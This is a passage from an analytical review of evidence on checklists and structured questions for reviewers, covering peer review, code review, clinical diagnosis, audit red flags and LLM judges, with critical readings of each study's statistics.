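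The referees' final recommendations matched exactly for 41% of manuscripts, compared with 31% at the same journals from 2019 to 2021, before the questions were introduced. The difference was statistically significant, but with only 107 manuscripts, the 41% could easily be off by nine points in either direction. The earlier figure also was not limited to the first two reports on each manuscript.

The study had no comparison group of manuscripts reviewed on the old form over the same period. It can show that referees will answer such questions and where their answers differ, but it cannot show that the questions raised agreement, because the manuscripts, referees and years also changed. Elsevier could have tested this by randomly assigning manuscripts to the old or new form. Malički and Mehmani acknowledge this limit. They did not assess whether the referees' comments were correct.

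They used the answers to improve the form. For some questions on the original, "yes" meant that no change was needed, and for others it meant that changes were needed. In the revised set of eight questions, they tried to make "yes" always mean that no change is needed, and they added the option "Beyond my expertise".

Elsevier's *Structured peer review question banks* now list these eight as the core questions for research articles. A question about serious flaws that invalidate the study is in the optional bank, so a referee could answer every core question without being asked about such flaws.

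The journal *mSphere* planned to try a similar form for six months, starting in November 2024, while keeping the traditional report. *Structured reviews pilot in mSphere* (Imperiale, 2024) presents the questions partly as a way for referees to check that their report covers everything critical.

### Reminding referees of reporting guidelines

Several randomised trials have tested whether checklists help referees improve the reporting of medical research. A reporting guideline lists the information that a paper must include, such as the planned sample size, so referees can use it to check for specific omissions. CONSORT covers reports of randomised trials, and SPIRIT covers trial protocols, the detailed plans that researchers publish before a trial.

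The earliest of these trials took place at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) randomly divided 129 manuscripts into four groups. Each manuscript went to two clinical referees. In one group, the referees also received a letter suggesting a reporting guideline. In another, a statistician also reviewed the paper. The third group had both additions, and the fourth had neither.

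Four years later, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues tested a more demanding method at the same journal, in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*. A senior statistician compared each manuscript with the relevant guideline and asked the authors for whatever was missing. This took about 70 minutes per paper and produced an average of 13.5 requests.

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two trials in which editorial offices emailed referees a list of ten important items that authors often report poorly, and asked them to check for these. One trial covered reports of randomised trials at seven journals, and the other covered protocols at *BMJ Open*.

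| Trial | What was added | Measure of the final paper | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Letter suggesting a guideline | Quality, 36 to 180 | 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1) |
| 2007 | A statistician | Quality, 36 to 180 | 5.5 (4.3 to 6.7) |
| 2011 | Guideline-based review by a statistician | Overall quality, 1 to 5 | 0.25 (−0.05 to 0.54) |
| 2023, trial reports | Email with ten items | Share of the items reported adequately | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
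| 2023, protocols | Email with ten items | Share of the items reported adequately | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

All these measures concern how well the final papers reported the research. The 2023 trials measured coverage most directly, but they measured whether authors covered the ten items, not whether referees did. None of the trials tested whether the journals accepted the right papers. The email made little difference to acceptance rates, which were 47.7% with it and 47.6% without it for trial reports, and 74.4% and 71.5% for protocols.

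The results probably differ mainly because of who did the checking. The statistician had the expertise and the job of going through the guideline, while the referees only received a suggestion on top of their usual work. In 2007 nobody asked whether the referees had followed it. Speich and colleagues think unpaid referees may be unwilling to take on another task and may know the guidelines no better than the authors do. Some may not have noticed the email.

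The referees also did not have to record an answer for each item, so these trials tested a reminder rather than a question set. Elsevier's form had spaces for all the answers, and nearly all the referees filled them in.

The reminders might also have improved the reviews without improving the papers, because authors can ignore a referee's request for a missing item. In the 2011 trial, authors followed the guideline-based requests less closely than those from ordinary referees, with average scores of 2.70 and 3.08 out of 5. Some information is also hard to supply at that stage. For example, authors cannot report how they planned their sample size if they never planned it.

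Even the benefit of the statistician's guideline-based review is uncertain, because the interval in the table includes zero. Four papers in the control group received the additional review by mistake. When Cobo and colleagues grouped papers by the reviews they actually received, the difference rose to 0.33 and the interval excluded zero, but this comparison is not fully randomised. The raters also guessed a paper's group correctly 62% of the time, so they may have favoured the papers with the additional review.

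That review combined another reader, statistical expertise and a guideline, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The 2007 trial suggests that the statistician mattered more than the list.

Speich and colleagues write that expert checking produced a strong improvement in two trials, the 2011 trial and a later one at *BMJ Open*. This overstates the result of the 2011 trial, whose investigators concluded that the effect was "not definitively demonstrated". The later trial was very small. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) had a CONSORT expert evaluate 12 manuscripts and compared them with 12 others.

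The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined the two trials at *Medicina Clínica* and found no clear effect of what it calls a reporting guideline checklist. Its total of 152 manuscripts matches 60 from the 2007 trial plus all 92 from the 2011 trial. The result averages the effects of two very different interventions, a letter to referees and more than an hour of a statistician's work, so it is weak evidence about either one.

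Only one of the studies of reporting guidelines measured correctness. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that early-career researchers who had received training and used an online tool based on CONSORT detected inadequate reporting in papers on randomised trials more accurately than the journals' usual review process did. Their advantage may come from the training or from having a narrower task, rather than from the tool's questions. The study measured their accuracy on particular omissions, not on whether a journal should publish the paper.

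### Step-by-step guidance for novice referees

Referees usually get a form when they are ready to write. In *ReviewFlow*, Sun and Chang (2024) tested software that also guides novices while they read. The software used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to write questions about the importance, novelty, validity and clarity of each section of a paper. It also suggested missing citations and sorted the referee's notes into an outline of strengths and weaknesses.

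Sixteen people, none of whom had reviewed for conferences more than twice, each reviewed two short papers. They used ReviewFlow for one paper and a plain version of the software for the other. The plain version let them highlight text and take notes, and included the conference's review guidelines.

| Measure, on average | ReviewFlow | Plain version | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths named | 2.38 | 1.91 | No |
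| Weaknesses named | 2.62 | 2.08 | No |
| Length of review (words) | 250.8 | 235.8 | No |
| Satisfaction with own review (1 to 7) | 4.35 | 4.00 | No |
| Reading time (minutes) | 26.9 | 19.2 | Yes |
| Writing time (minutes) | 15.5 | 15.7 | No |
| Confidence about writing another review (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 3.92 | Yes |

The counts of strengths and weaknesses measure coverage most directly. Both were higher with ReviewFlow, but with 16 participants, differences of about half a point could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that participants identified more pros and cons.

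Two experienced referees also rated the reviews for tone, comprehensiveness, constructiveness and justification. Only comprehensiveness improved significantly, with a reported *p* of 0.04. But in a comparison of two conditions, the reported test statistic, *F* = 3.55, corresponds to a *p* of at least about 0.06, so even this result is doubtful.

The raters also defined a comprehensive review partly by its organisation, since it had to include a summary, strengths, weaknesses and a clear description of concerns. ReviewFlow arranged referees' notes under almost the same headings, so a tidier layout could have raised the score even if the referee had noticed nothing new.

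Participants still struggled to suggest fixes for the weaknesses they found. The guidance does not seem to have changed their verdicts either, as 40% recommended rejection in both conditions. The conference had accepted both papers, but that does not prove that the participants who recommended rejection were wrong.

The novices spent about eight more minutes reading and became more confident, which may be worthwhile in training. But the experiment tested all of ReviewFlow's features together, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that the questions caused it. Participants also rated the outline of their notes as more useful than the questions.

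### Checklists for code review

In code review, a developer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program before it is added. Researchers can plant faults in the change and count how many the reviewer finds, so a reviewer's correctness is easier to measure than in journal peer review.

Earlier comparisons of checklists with unaided reading gave mixed results. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites one study in which students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, and three that found no significant difference.

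Wurzel Gonçalves (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested whether developers also need to be told how to work through a checklist. Professional developers reviewed three code changes either unaided, with an ordinary checklist, or with a guided checklist that set out a reviewing strategy. The study found no strong relationship between the guidance and how effectively or efficiently they reviewed.

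*Checklists make for better software*, an article in the magazine Horizons, gives a more favourable account of the same study. Wurzel Gonçalves says in it that a simple checklist gave better results for complex changes because reviewers could find their own way through the code, whereas the guided version restricted them. The article also says that the participants had little experience of code review and generally performed poorly. The study may therefore not show what a checklist would do for experts.

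### Being told what to look for

Reviewers who receive a checklist of security questions get both the questions and the message that security matters. Braz and colleagues separated the effects of the two in an online experiment with 150 participants, mostly professional developers.

Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of code, which let people register for a website. The code contained two security flaws. When a database error occurred, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

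One group received no special instructions. The other three were told that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a software vulnerability. Two of these groups also had to work through a checklist. One group had a general checklist of 22 questions, and the other had only the seven relevant to this code. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the two flaws.

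| Group | Developers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Told to look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Told, with general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Told, with tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction by itself roughly tripled the probability that a developer would find at least one flaw, from about 24% among those without it to 72% among all those who received it. The paper describes detection as eight times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

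Neither checklist produced a significant further gain. Detection of the MD5 flaw was seven percentage points higher with the tailored checklist, but the groups were so small that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 28. The experiment therefore does not rule out a useful benefit.

If Braz and colleagues had compared only the first and third groups, they would have seen detection of the MD5 flaw rise from 21% to 57%, and the checklist would have seemed very effective. Any trial that compares a single-subject checklist to no instructions has this problem. Similarly, a warning that people usually miss many objectives helped students list their objectives for an internship much more than adding headings did.

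No group received a checklist without the instruction, so the experiment does not show whether a checklist can replace the instruction. It probably could to some extent, since the questions make their subject obvious.

The developers' comments help explain why the checklists added so little. Those who found the MD5 flaw without the checklist mostly said they already knew about it. Others did not know enough to recognise it, including one who had thought MD5 was a good choice. If asked about the method, that developer would confidently give a wrong answer. A few developers ignored the checklist or read it after finishing the review.

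But the checklist did work as a memory cue for some developers. One had not noticed which method the code used, and remembered the problem with MD5 when they saw the checklist. Of the 76 developers with a checklist, 32 said it helped.

The experiment measured how well developers found two known flaws, not whether they would have rightly approved or rejected the change. Of the 522 people who followed the link to the study, most left before the end, and the analysis includes 150. If the checklists led less patient developers to quit, those who remained in the checklist groups may not be comparable with those in the other groups.

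Developers who were not told to look for security flaws often said they had concentrated on other things, such as the code's structure and readability. Those who were told may have paid less attention to such matters, but the experiment could not detect this drawback because the researchers had deliberately removed other problems from the code, leaving little else to miss. A team that also worries about speed, accessibility and lost data would need an instruction for each, and these would soon amount to a checklist.

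## Trials with clinicians and auditors

Medical researchers usually know the right diagnosis for the cases they use, so they can count a clinician's mistakes as well as measure agreement. In several experiments, clinicians made a diagnosis first and then checked it against a list. Their task was much like a reviewer's, except that they were judging their own work.

### Checking a heart trace

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from 12 viewpoints, called leads. ECGs suit checklist experiments because the recording contains nearly everything the reader needs.

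Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013), in *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, had 15 cardiology fellows interpret 12 difficult ECGs and then look at all 12 again. The fellows had 8 to 11 years of experience reading ECGs. For the first six, the researchers asked them only to verify their interpretation. For the other six, the fellows also had a checklist with instructions to calculate the heart rate, scan the whole strip for the rhythm, consider whether each chamber was enlarged, look for signs of poor blood supply, and check the intervals between waves. The researchers counted each missed or wrong diagnosis as an error.

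| | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations checked | 89 | 89 |
| Errors before checking | 148 | 134 |
| Errors after checking | 145 | 108 |
| Interpretations improved | 8 | 19 |
| Interpretations made worse | 7 | 4 |
| Average checking time | 35 seconds | 63 seconds |

The fellows removed about 19% of their errors with the checklist and about 2% without it. When they looked again without the list, they introduced almost as many errors as they corrected. The list helped even though the fellows said they already used a checklist-like approach for about two-thirds of the ECGs they read at work.

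However, every fellow checked six ECGs without the list before receiving it, so that no one could use it from memory. Practice at rechecking may therefore explain some of the improvement.

*Content-Specific Checklists*, a table from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports 0.39 errors with a checklist and 1.04 without. Both figures come from the original paper, which averaged the errors in new interpretations with the errors removed during rechecking, counted as negative numbers. They exaggerate the difference because new interpretations made up two-thirds of the total without a checklist but only half with one. If new interpretations and rechecks had equal weight, the figure without a checklist would be about 0.78.

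### What the checklist changed

Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015) randomised the order of the two conditions in a later experiment, *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*. Sixteen cardiology residents interpreted 12 ECGs and checked half of them with a checklist and half after simply being asked to check. They corrected 0.27 errors per ECG with the checklist and 0.04 without it, very close to the earlier result.

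An eye tracker recorded where the residents looked while checking. With the list, they spent 32 seconds on each ECG instead of 21, and their eyes came to rest 88 times instead of 52. They looked at 65% of the leads, compared with 55%, and made a larger share of short eye movements, which suggests they examined details more closely. But the residents had no time limit, and Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time could explain the whole benefit.

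Re-examining the patient may matter more than the checklist itself. In *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2013), 191 residents examined a heart and lung simulator, gave a diagnosis and then went through a checklist. Only half of them could re-examine the simulator while using the checklist. Of those who could, ten changed to the right diagnosis and one to a wrong one. Of those who could not, two changed to the right diagnosis and two to a wrong one.

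Every resident had the checklist, so the experiment does not show whether a second examination without it would have worked as well. It does suggest that a checklist helps little if the reviewer cannot go back to the evidence. For example, the online shop's data manager would gain little from a question about legal holds if they could read only the agent's brief.

### A benefit that did not reappear

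The same ECG checklist had much less effect in a larger comparison, *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (2019). Its 61 participants, 40 novices and 21 experienced trainees, each interpreted 20 ECGs and then checked their answers. One group used the ECG checklist, another used a checklist of common biases, and a third received only a general instruction to review their answers carefully. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the groups.

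Half of the ECGs made a particular bias more likely. Some came with notes that suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and others had a second important abnormality that a reader might miss after finding the first. Participants made more errors on these ECGs, and the checklist of biases did not reduce those errors.

Participants revised only 97 of 1,220 interpretations (8%), and the revisions barely changed the average number of errors in those interpretations, which was 1.87 before and 1.86 after. A second look can also reduce accuracy. In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, 14 people read X-rays with help from AI, and after a checklist three of them were less accurate and none were more accurate.

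The results may differ because the 2019 ECGs were easier. The experienced trainees made 0.60 errors per ECG, compared with 1.58 for the fellows in 2013, so they had fewer errors to correct. But the novices made 1.52 errors per ECG, almost as many as those fellows, and the checklist did not help them significantly either. The 2019 experiment also assigned different people to each group, which makes a small benefit harder to detect than when the same people try both methods.

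There is even less evidence from outside the laboratory. AHRQ lists a study by Ely and Graber (2015) in which primary care doctors used a list of possible diagnoses in their clinics, with no significant difference between the groups. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2019) looked for interventions that clinicians had used with real patients and found 26 studies, most of them on computer systems.

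### Can a checklist supply missing knowledge?

*Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* (Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a checklist with doctors who are not heart specialists. Thirty-one primary care paediatricians in the Balearic Islands each read the same ten ECGs from children aged 10 to 12. Five showed signs of a condition that can cause sudden cardiac death. Seventeen paediatricians, chosen at random, received a checklist of ten warning signs, and the other 14 read the ECGs as usual.

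Paediatricians with the checklist recognised 72.5% of the dangerous ECGs and those without it recognised 79.2%, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.33). With so few readings, the checklist's true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 20 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The two groups also referred children to a cardiologist appropriately at almost the same rate. However, the paper's table of referrals lists 155 decisions for the group without the checklist, which read only 140 ECGs, so at least some of the table's figures are wrong.

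Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist may not be enough when the main problem is a lack of expertise. On this view, a checklist can remind doctors of what they already know but cannot teach them something new while they work. This would fit the case of the developer who thought MD5 was a good way to protect passwords.

If checklists work by reminding people of what they already know, experts should gain more from them than novices, who know less. In *Finding and fixing mistakes*, Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer (2014) had 44 clinicians check ten ECGs each.

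| Experience | Clinicians | Errors per person before checking | Errors corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 16 | 32.4 | 2.6 | 8.0% |
| Intermediate | 20 | 30.5 | 1.6 | 5.2% |
| Expert | 8 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 3.0% |

If anything, novices gained more. The paper's abstract says that they benefited disproportionately, but the differences were not significant (*p* = 0.20), and nobody checked without a list for comparison. Novices also had twice as many errors to find, some of which may have been careless mistakes about things they knew. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against the explanation. Costa-Orvay and colleagues cite earlier research for both the claim that checklists especially help experts and the claim that they especially help novices.

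The paediatricians' checklist also named the diseases that each sign might indicate and gave numerical limits, such as 0.44 seconds for a corrected QT interval in boys, above which the doctor should consider long QT syndrome. Medical students tested by Kämmer and colleagues were more accurate when their checklist named the right disease, so a list can evidently supply some facts. It is less likely to supply the skill needed to measure an interval correctly or recognise an unusual wave.

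A better study would first measure which conditions each paediatrician knew and could recognise, then test whether the checklist helped only with those. Costa-Orvay and colleagues did not measure this, so their explanation remains a guess.

The wording may also have caused mistakes. "Yes" meant an abnormality for nine of the ten items, but a normal finding for the first, which asked whether the normal link between two waves was preserved. A doctor answering quickly could easily tick the wrong box. Elsevier's referees had a similar problem with what "yes" meant on their first form.

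General prompts seem even less effective than lists of medical content. AHRQ describes a randomised trial in which O'Sullivan and Schofield found that the mnemonic SLOW had no effect on doctors' accuracy. Doctors using SLOW ask themselves whether they are sure and why, what is lacking in the data, what if the opposite were true, and what else the illness could be. In an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues, a list of possible diagnoses improved medical students' accuracy in difficult cases, whereas a general checklist did not. In easy cases, students were less accurate with a checklist than when they followed their intuition.

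AHRQ concludes that content-specific lists are more promising but that the evidence is "relatively thin". These results are discouraging for generic question sets. But the five questions might do better or worse than SLOW, because most of SLOW prompts doctors to reconsider their own reasoning, while "who" and "when" ask for facts about the case.

### Formal criteria in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have detailed lists of criteria for each disorder, but they often diagnose by comparing a patient with their idea of a typical case. In *Operational criteria application does not change clinicians' opinion*, Rocha Neto, Lessa and colleagues (2024) asked 17 psychiatry residents in Rio de Janeiro to check such diagnoses against the formal criteria. Each resident reviewed five of their own patients.

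The paper concludes that the criteria had no statistically relevant influence on the diagnoses. Yet the residents changed their diagnosis for 25 of the 85 patients (29.4%). They changed seven of the 12 diagnoses of depression, but one of the 20 in the schizophrenia group.

The conclusion depends on which statistical test is used. The Stuart–Maxwell test compares the total number of patients with each type of diagnosis before and after the check. If a clinic changed ten patients from depression to anxiety and another ten from anxiety to depression, the test would find no change because the totals would be the same, even though twenty patients would have a different diagnosis. Among the residents' patients, anxiety disorders rose only from 14 to 17 and personality disorders fell from 23 to 19, because many individual changes cancelled out.

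Rocha Neto and colleagues report that changes in diagnosis would have affected treatment for 20.2% of patients, although by their own definition their table shows 14 of 84, or about 17%. This is a substantial effect for a checklist, but nobody established which diagnoses were right, so some patients may have ended up with a worse one. The study also had no group that reviewed its cases without the criteria, so a second look alone might have produced some of the changes.

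*An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* (Cwik, Papen and colleagues, 2016) used cases with known answers and included a comparison group. In an online survey, 475 German psychotherapists diagnosed three written cases: major depression, generalised anxiety disorder and borderline personality disorder. Therapists in the checklist group chose a diagnosis, which opened a list of its symptoms. They marked whether the case mentioned each symptom and then decided whether the case met the criteria. They could switch to another diagnosis and its list.

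The checklists made therapists less likely to add a second, incorrect diagnosis in all three cases. They also made a wrong main diagnosis less likely in the anxiety and borderline personality disorder cases. But in the depression case, the odds of giving no diagnosis rather than the right one were about 20 times as high with the checklist. The confidence interval is wide, about 5 to 100 times, but even the lower end is a large effect. Therapists with checklists were more confident in their diagnoses in all three cases, including the depression case.

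The description of the depressed patient included everything needed to diagnose major depression but did not mention suicidal behaviour, a usual symptom that the diagnosis does not require. Some therapists may have withheld the diagnosis because this symptom was missing, although the researchers did not ask for their reasons. Cwik and colleagues point out that the checklist listed the symptoms but not the full diagnostic criteria.

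The comparison is less secure than random assignment would normally make it. Of the 834 people who responded, 357 did not finish, and the remaining members of the two groups differed from each other in age and experience. Cwik and colleagues adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for unmeasured ones, such as patience with forms.

### Warning signs of fraud

Auditors use questionnaires about warning signs, or red flags, to judge the risk that a company's managers have falsified its accounts. According to *Measurement and Combination of Red Flags*, researchers mostly recorded each sign as a "yes" or a "no", and the professional guidance did not explain how to measure or combine the signs. The paper proposes using fuzzy sets, which allow a sign to be partly present. An auditor could then record that a manager had been somewhat evasive instead of having to choose between honest and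 dishonest.

A longer questionnaire can help auditors notice more signs but still lead them to assess the risk less accurately, because many reassuring answers can outweigh one serious warning.

Suppose that 1% of an audit firm's clients commit fraud. Managers lie to the auditor at 40% of the fraudulent companies and 2% of the honest ones. An auditor who catches a manager lying should multiply the odds of fraud by 40/2, or 20:

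1 to 99 becomes 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%.

The firm now adds 30 weak signs, such as rapid staff turnover, each of which occurs at 11% of fraudulent companies and 10% of honest ones. The auditor finds none of them. If the signs are independent, each "no" multiplies the odds by 0.89/0.90, and 30 of them multiply the odds by about 0.72:

20 to 99 becomes 14.3 to 99, a probability of about 13%.

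The risk has hardly fallen and is still about 13 times the average. But an auditor who counts ticks sees one "yes" out of 31 and may conclude that the client is safe. The longer list has made the lie easier to discount, even though the auditor recorded it.

The firm could avoid this with a veto, where a "yes" to any of the few strong signs would require further investigation. It could also ask auditors to explain what each sign means for this client.

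### Ticking without checking

These examples assume that the reviewer answers each question honestly, but a form with every box ticked doesn't show whether the reviewer checked anything.

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is probably the best-known checklist in medicine. The operating team stops at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The checklist guides a team's actions more than a reviewer's judgment. If a nurse asks whether the patient has had antibiotics and the answer is no, somebody can give them at once, but ticking off a step that nobody carried out doesn't help the patient.

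Hospitals can easily count completed forms, but the count does not show how often teams really stopped and checked. If complications did not fall after a hospital introduced the checklist, its managers could not tell from the forms whether the checklist was ineffective or staff had merely filled it in. Even a clear success in surgery would not show that a checklist improves a reviewer's verdict, because the benefit might come from better teamwork or from steps staff would otherwise have skipped.

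Researchers who study judgment have the same difficulty. Rocha Neto and colleagues did not know how closely the residents had followed the criteria. A resident who was sure of a diagnosis could have ticked whichever criteria supported it.

Eye tracking can show whether somebody looked at the evidence, but few organisations could use it routinely. The time spent is easier to record. In the study of 44 clinicians, the experts took about 20 seconds on average to complete 15 checks, little more than a second each, covering four heart chambers, five areas of heart muscle, three intervals, and the rate, rhythm and axis. The average is imprecise because there were only eight experts. Sibbald and colleagues did not observe what the experts did in that time. Some may have ticked the items without looking again, while others may have had little left to check after covering the same points in their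 first reading.

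## AI reviewers that answer a question set

People filling in a long form are tempted to tick boxes without checking because checking takes time, but time matters much less for a language model. In *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o graded 1,600 summaries, answering roughly 100 yes-or-no questions about each, for about $22 in total.

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or checks text, code or another model's output. Most of the evidence on AI reviewers with question sets comes from tests of LLM judges, and most of those tests measure how closely a judge agrees with people. They provide less evidence about whether the judge is right, and very little about whether it was asked the right questions.

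### From questions to a score

In CheckEval, one of the earlier methods, people first divide a broad quality into narrower ones. For example, they divide the fluency of a summary into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. Lee and colleagues tried having a model do this, but the model mixed up qualities that were meant to be separate, such as fluency and coherence.

People then write a few starting questions, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?", and a model adds more. Some of the added questions cover related matters, such as whether every sentence is complete, and others are more specific, such as whether the names of people and places are spelled correctly. The model also removes questions that overlap, that concern a different quality, or for which "yes" would not mean a better text.

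Finally, the judge reads the text and answers every question. The score is the share of "yes" answers (15 out of 20 gives 0.75). All the questions count equally, so a serious fault may barely lower the score.

The judge answers a group of related questions at once. With human reviewers this might produce a halo effect, but Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference in a pilot test when they asked the questions one at a time.

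*Ticking all the boxes* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024) introduced TICK, another early method, in which a model writes all the questions. The model writes between two and eight questions for each task. If the task is to write a 250-word letter of recommendation, one question might be about the letter's length. Writing a new content-specific list for every case would be far too much work for a person. *AutoChecklist* (2026) describes a software library of ten published methods of this kind. The methods differ in whether the model sees a good answer before writing the questions, whether the questions have weights, and whether there is a round of revision.

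CheckEval does not require its judges to give evidence for their answers. If the answer to "Does each sentence directly relate to the topic being discussed?" is "no", the reader knows which question lowered the text's score. That is more useful than a score of 2 out of 5 alone, but the reader still has to find the off-topic sentence. An organisation can make it easier to find by requiring a quotation or paragraph number with each answer, which also makes invented evidence easy to catch.

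An AI reviewer can cite real evidence that doesn't help the reader much. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to assess cases from the European Court of Human Rights and cite the facts by paragraph number. Every paragraph it cited existed, but it cited about 21 per case, compared with about 13 in the court's own assessments, so a reader would still have to work out which ones mattered.

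### Comparisons with a single grade

Lee and colleagues compared CheckEval with G-Eval, in which the judge gives one grade for each quality, usually from 1 to 5. They used 12 models as judges and two collections of texts that people had graded. The table shows how closely the 12 models agreed with one another on two statistics that, like Cohen's kappa, correct for chance agreement.

| Texts | Statistic | Single grade | Checklist |
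|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Summaries | Fleiss' kappa | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Replies in conversations | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Replies in conversations | Fleiss' kappa | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The checklist improved agreement in every row, by 0.11 to 0.39 depending on the statistic. Even the largest gain is smaller than the 0.45 in the paper's abstract.

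Agreement with people improved less, and mostly for models that had graded poorly without a checklist. On the summaries, GPT-4o's correlation with the human grades rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while that of the best judge, Mistral Large, rose only from 0.52 to 0.55. Mistral Small and Qwen2.5-72B did worse with the checklist on conversations. People also still disagreed when answering yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.53 among three people who applied the checklist for relevance.

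Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested when a checklist is worth using. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways, and eight models used them to choose the better answer in each of 885 pairs and to grade 250 single answers from 1 to 5.

Checklists helped more when models judged pairs of answers than when they judged single answers. On pairs, six of the eight models were least accurate without a checklist. Using a checklist only when a model's repeated verdicts on the same pair disagreed made a significant difference in 20 of 48 comparisons. For single answers, selective use made no significant difference in any comparison. No single way of writing the checklist was best for every model.

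The human grades may be part of the problem. When people graded single answers, their grades correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones, so even an excellent judge could not have matched them closely. Furuhashi and colleagues also looked at checklists that had moved one small model's scores away from the human grades. About 40% of the questions contributed to this, usually by a small amount. Yet when the researchers read a sample of these questions, they considered more than 85% usable.

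The judges in both studies were models from 2024 or early 2025. Raina and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.4. Their experiment is also closer to a real review, because the model had to decide whether a state had violated the right to freedom of expression. In one condition, it received only the facts and the relevant law. In another, it also received an expert's list of four steps: whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

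| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Steps present in the assessment | 96% | 100% |
| Thoroughness of the steps, rated by law students (0 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.45 |
| Verdicts that matched the court's | 82% | 77% |

The list made the assessments more thorough but did not improve the verdicts. The difference in the last row is a single case out of 22, so the list probably did no harm. A reviewer that always answered "violation" would also have been right 77% of the time. GPT-5.4 evidently already knew the four steps, so the list added little.

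One case shows how a model can answer a question and then ignore the answer. A prisoner in Turkey had complained about not receiving printouts and photocopies sent to him. With the expert's list, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. Such a finding should have settled the case, like a veto, but the model went on to the remaining steps and did not base its verdict on it. (The court itself accepted that the interference had a legal basis.)

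### Checking claims with the five questions

Fact-checkers often label a whole claim "false" or "half true" without saying which part is wrong. *FACTIFY-5WQA* (2023) proposes splitting claims by who, what, when, where and why, and checking each part separately. It provides 391,041 claims with questions and answers for training and testing software.

Suppose someone claims that the mayor closed the old bridge on Monday because of cracks. A program can answer "Who closed the bridge?", "When?" and so on, first from the claim and then from a reliable article. If the article gives the day as Thursday, only the answers to "When?" will differ, and a person can see at once what is wrong.

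*Overview of Factify5WQA* (Suresh, Rani et al., 2024) describes a competition based on this idea. The best team classified 69.56% of claims correctly, but to tell whether the five questions helped, we would also need the same system's score without them. The organisers scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. BLEU is a poor fit because "the mayor" and the mayor's name refer to the same person but have no words in common.

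A related project, *FACTIFY3M* (2023), extends the method to claims with images. People checked a sample of 3,500 items and found that "why" was missing for most of them. The questions come from the claim, so a claim that gives no reason produces no "why" question. But if the AI agent in the online shop had proposed deleting 40,000 accounts without giving a purpose, the data manager should have asked for one. A program that takes its questions from the proposal would not ask, because it can only check what the proposal says.

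### Noticing what is missing

The best recent evidence on whether AI reviewers notice gaps comes from *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests them on 58 design proposals for software, including Linux and Python. Experts on each project had already discussed these proposals in public. The researchers turned the faults the experts found and the changes they agreed on into 1,726 criteria. For each proposal, an AI agent received the original version, the program's code and earlier proposals, but not the discussion, and had to list faults and suggest changes.

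One proposal for Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs across many computers, would let an application divide its work into several groups, with all the parts of a group starting together. But it did not specify whether one group could start if there was no room for another. A reviewer has to notice this omission, which would be a problem even if every sentence in the proposal were correct.

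Omissions made up 58% of the faults the experts raised. On average, the 23 agents found only 22.8% of these omissions, a lower share than they found of statements that were ambiguous, inconsistent with the existing system, or ineffective. This average includes some cheap models. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 overall, where 1 means matching everything the experts agreed on.

Of the criteria, 35.6% were met by none of the 23 agents. If each agent had met 20% of the criteria and their misses had been unrelated, only 0.8²³, or about 0.6%, would have been missed by all 23. Some criteria are harder than others, so the actual figure should be higher than that, but the gap is very large. AI reviewers evidently miss many of the same things, and running several of them is a poor substitute for a person who knows something different.

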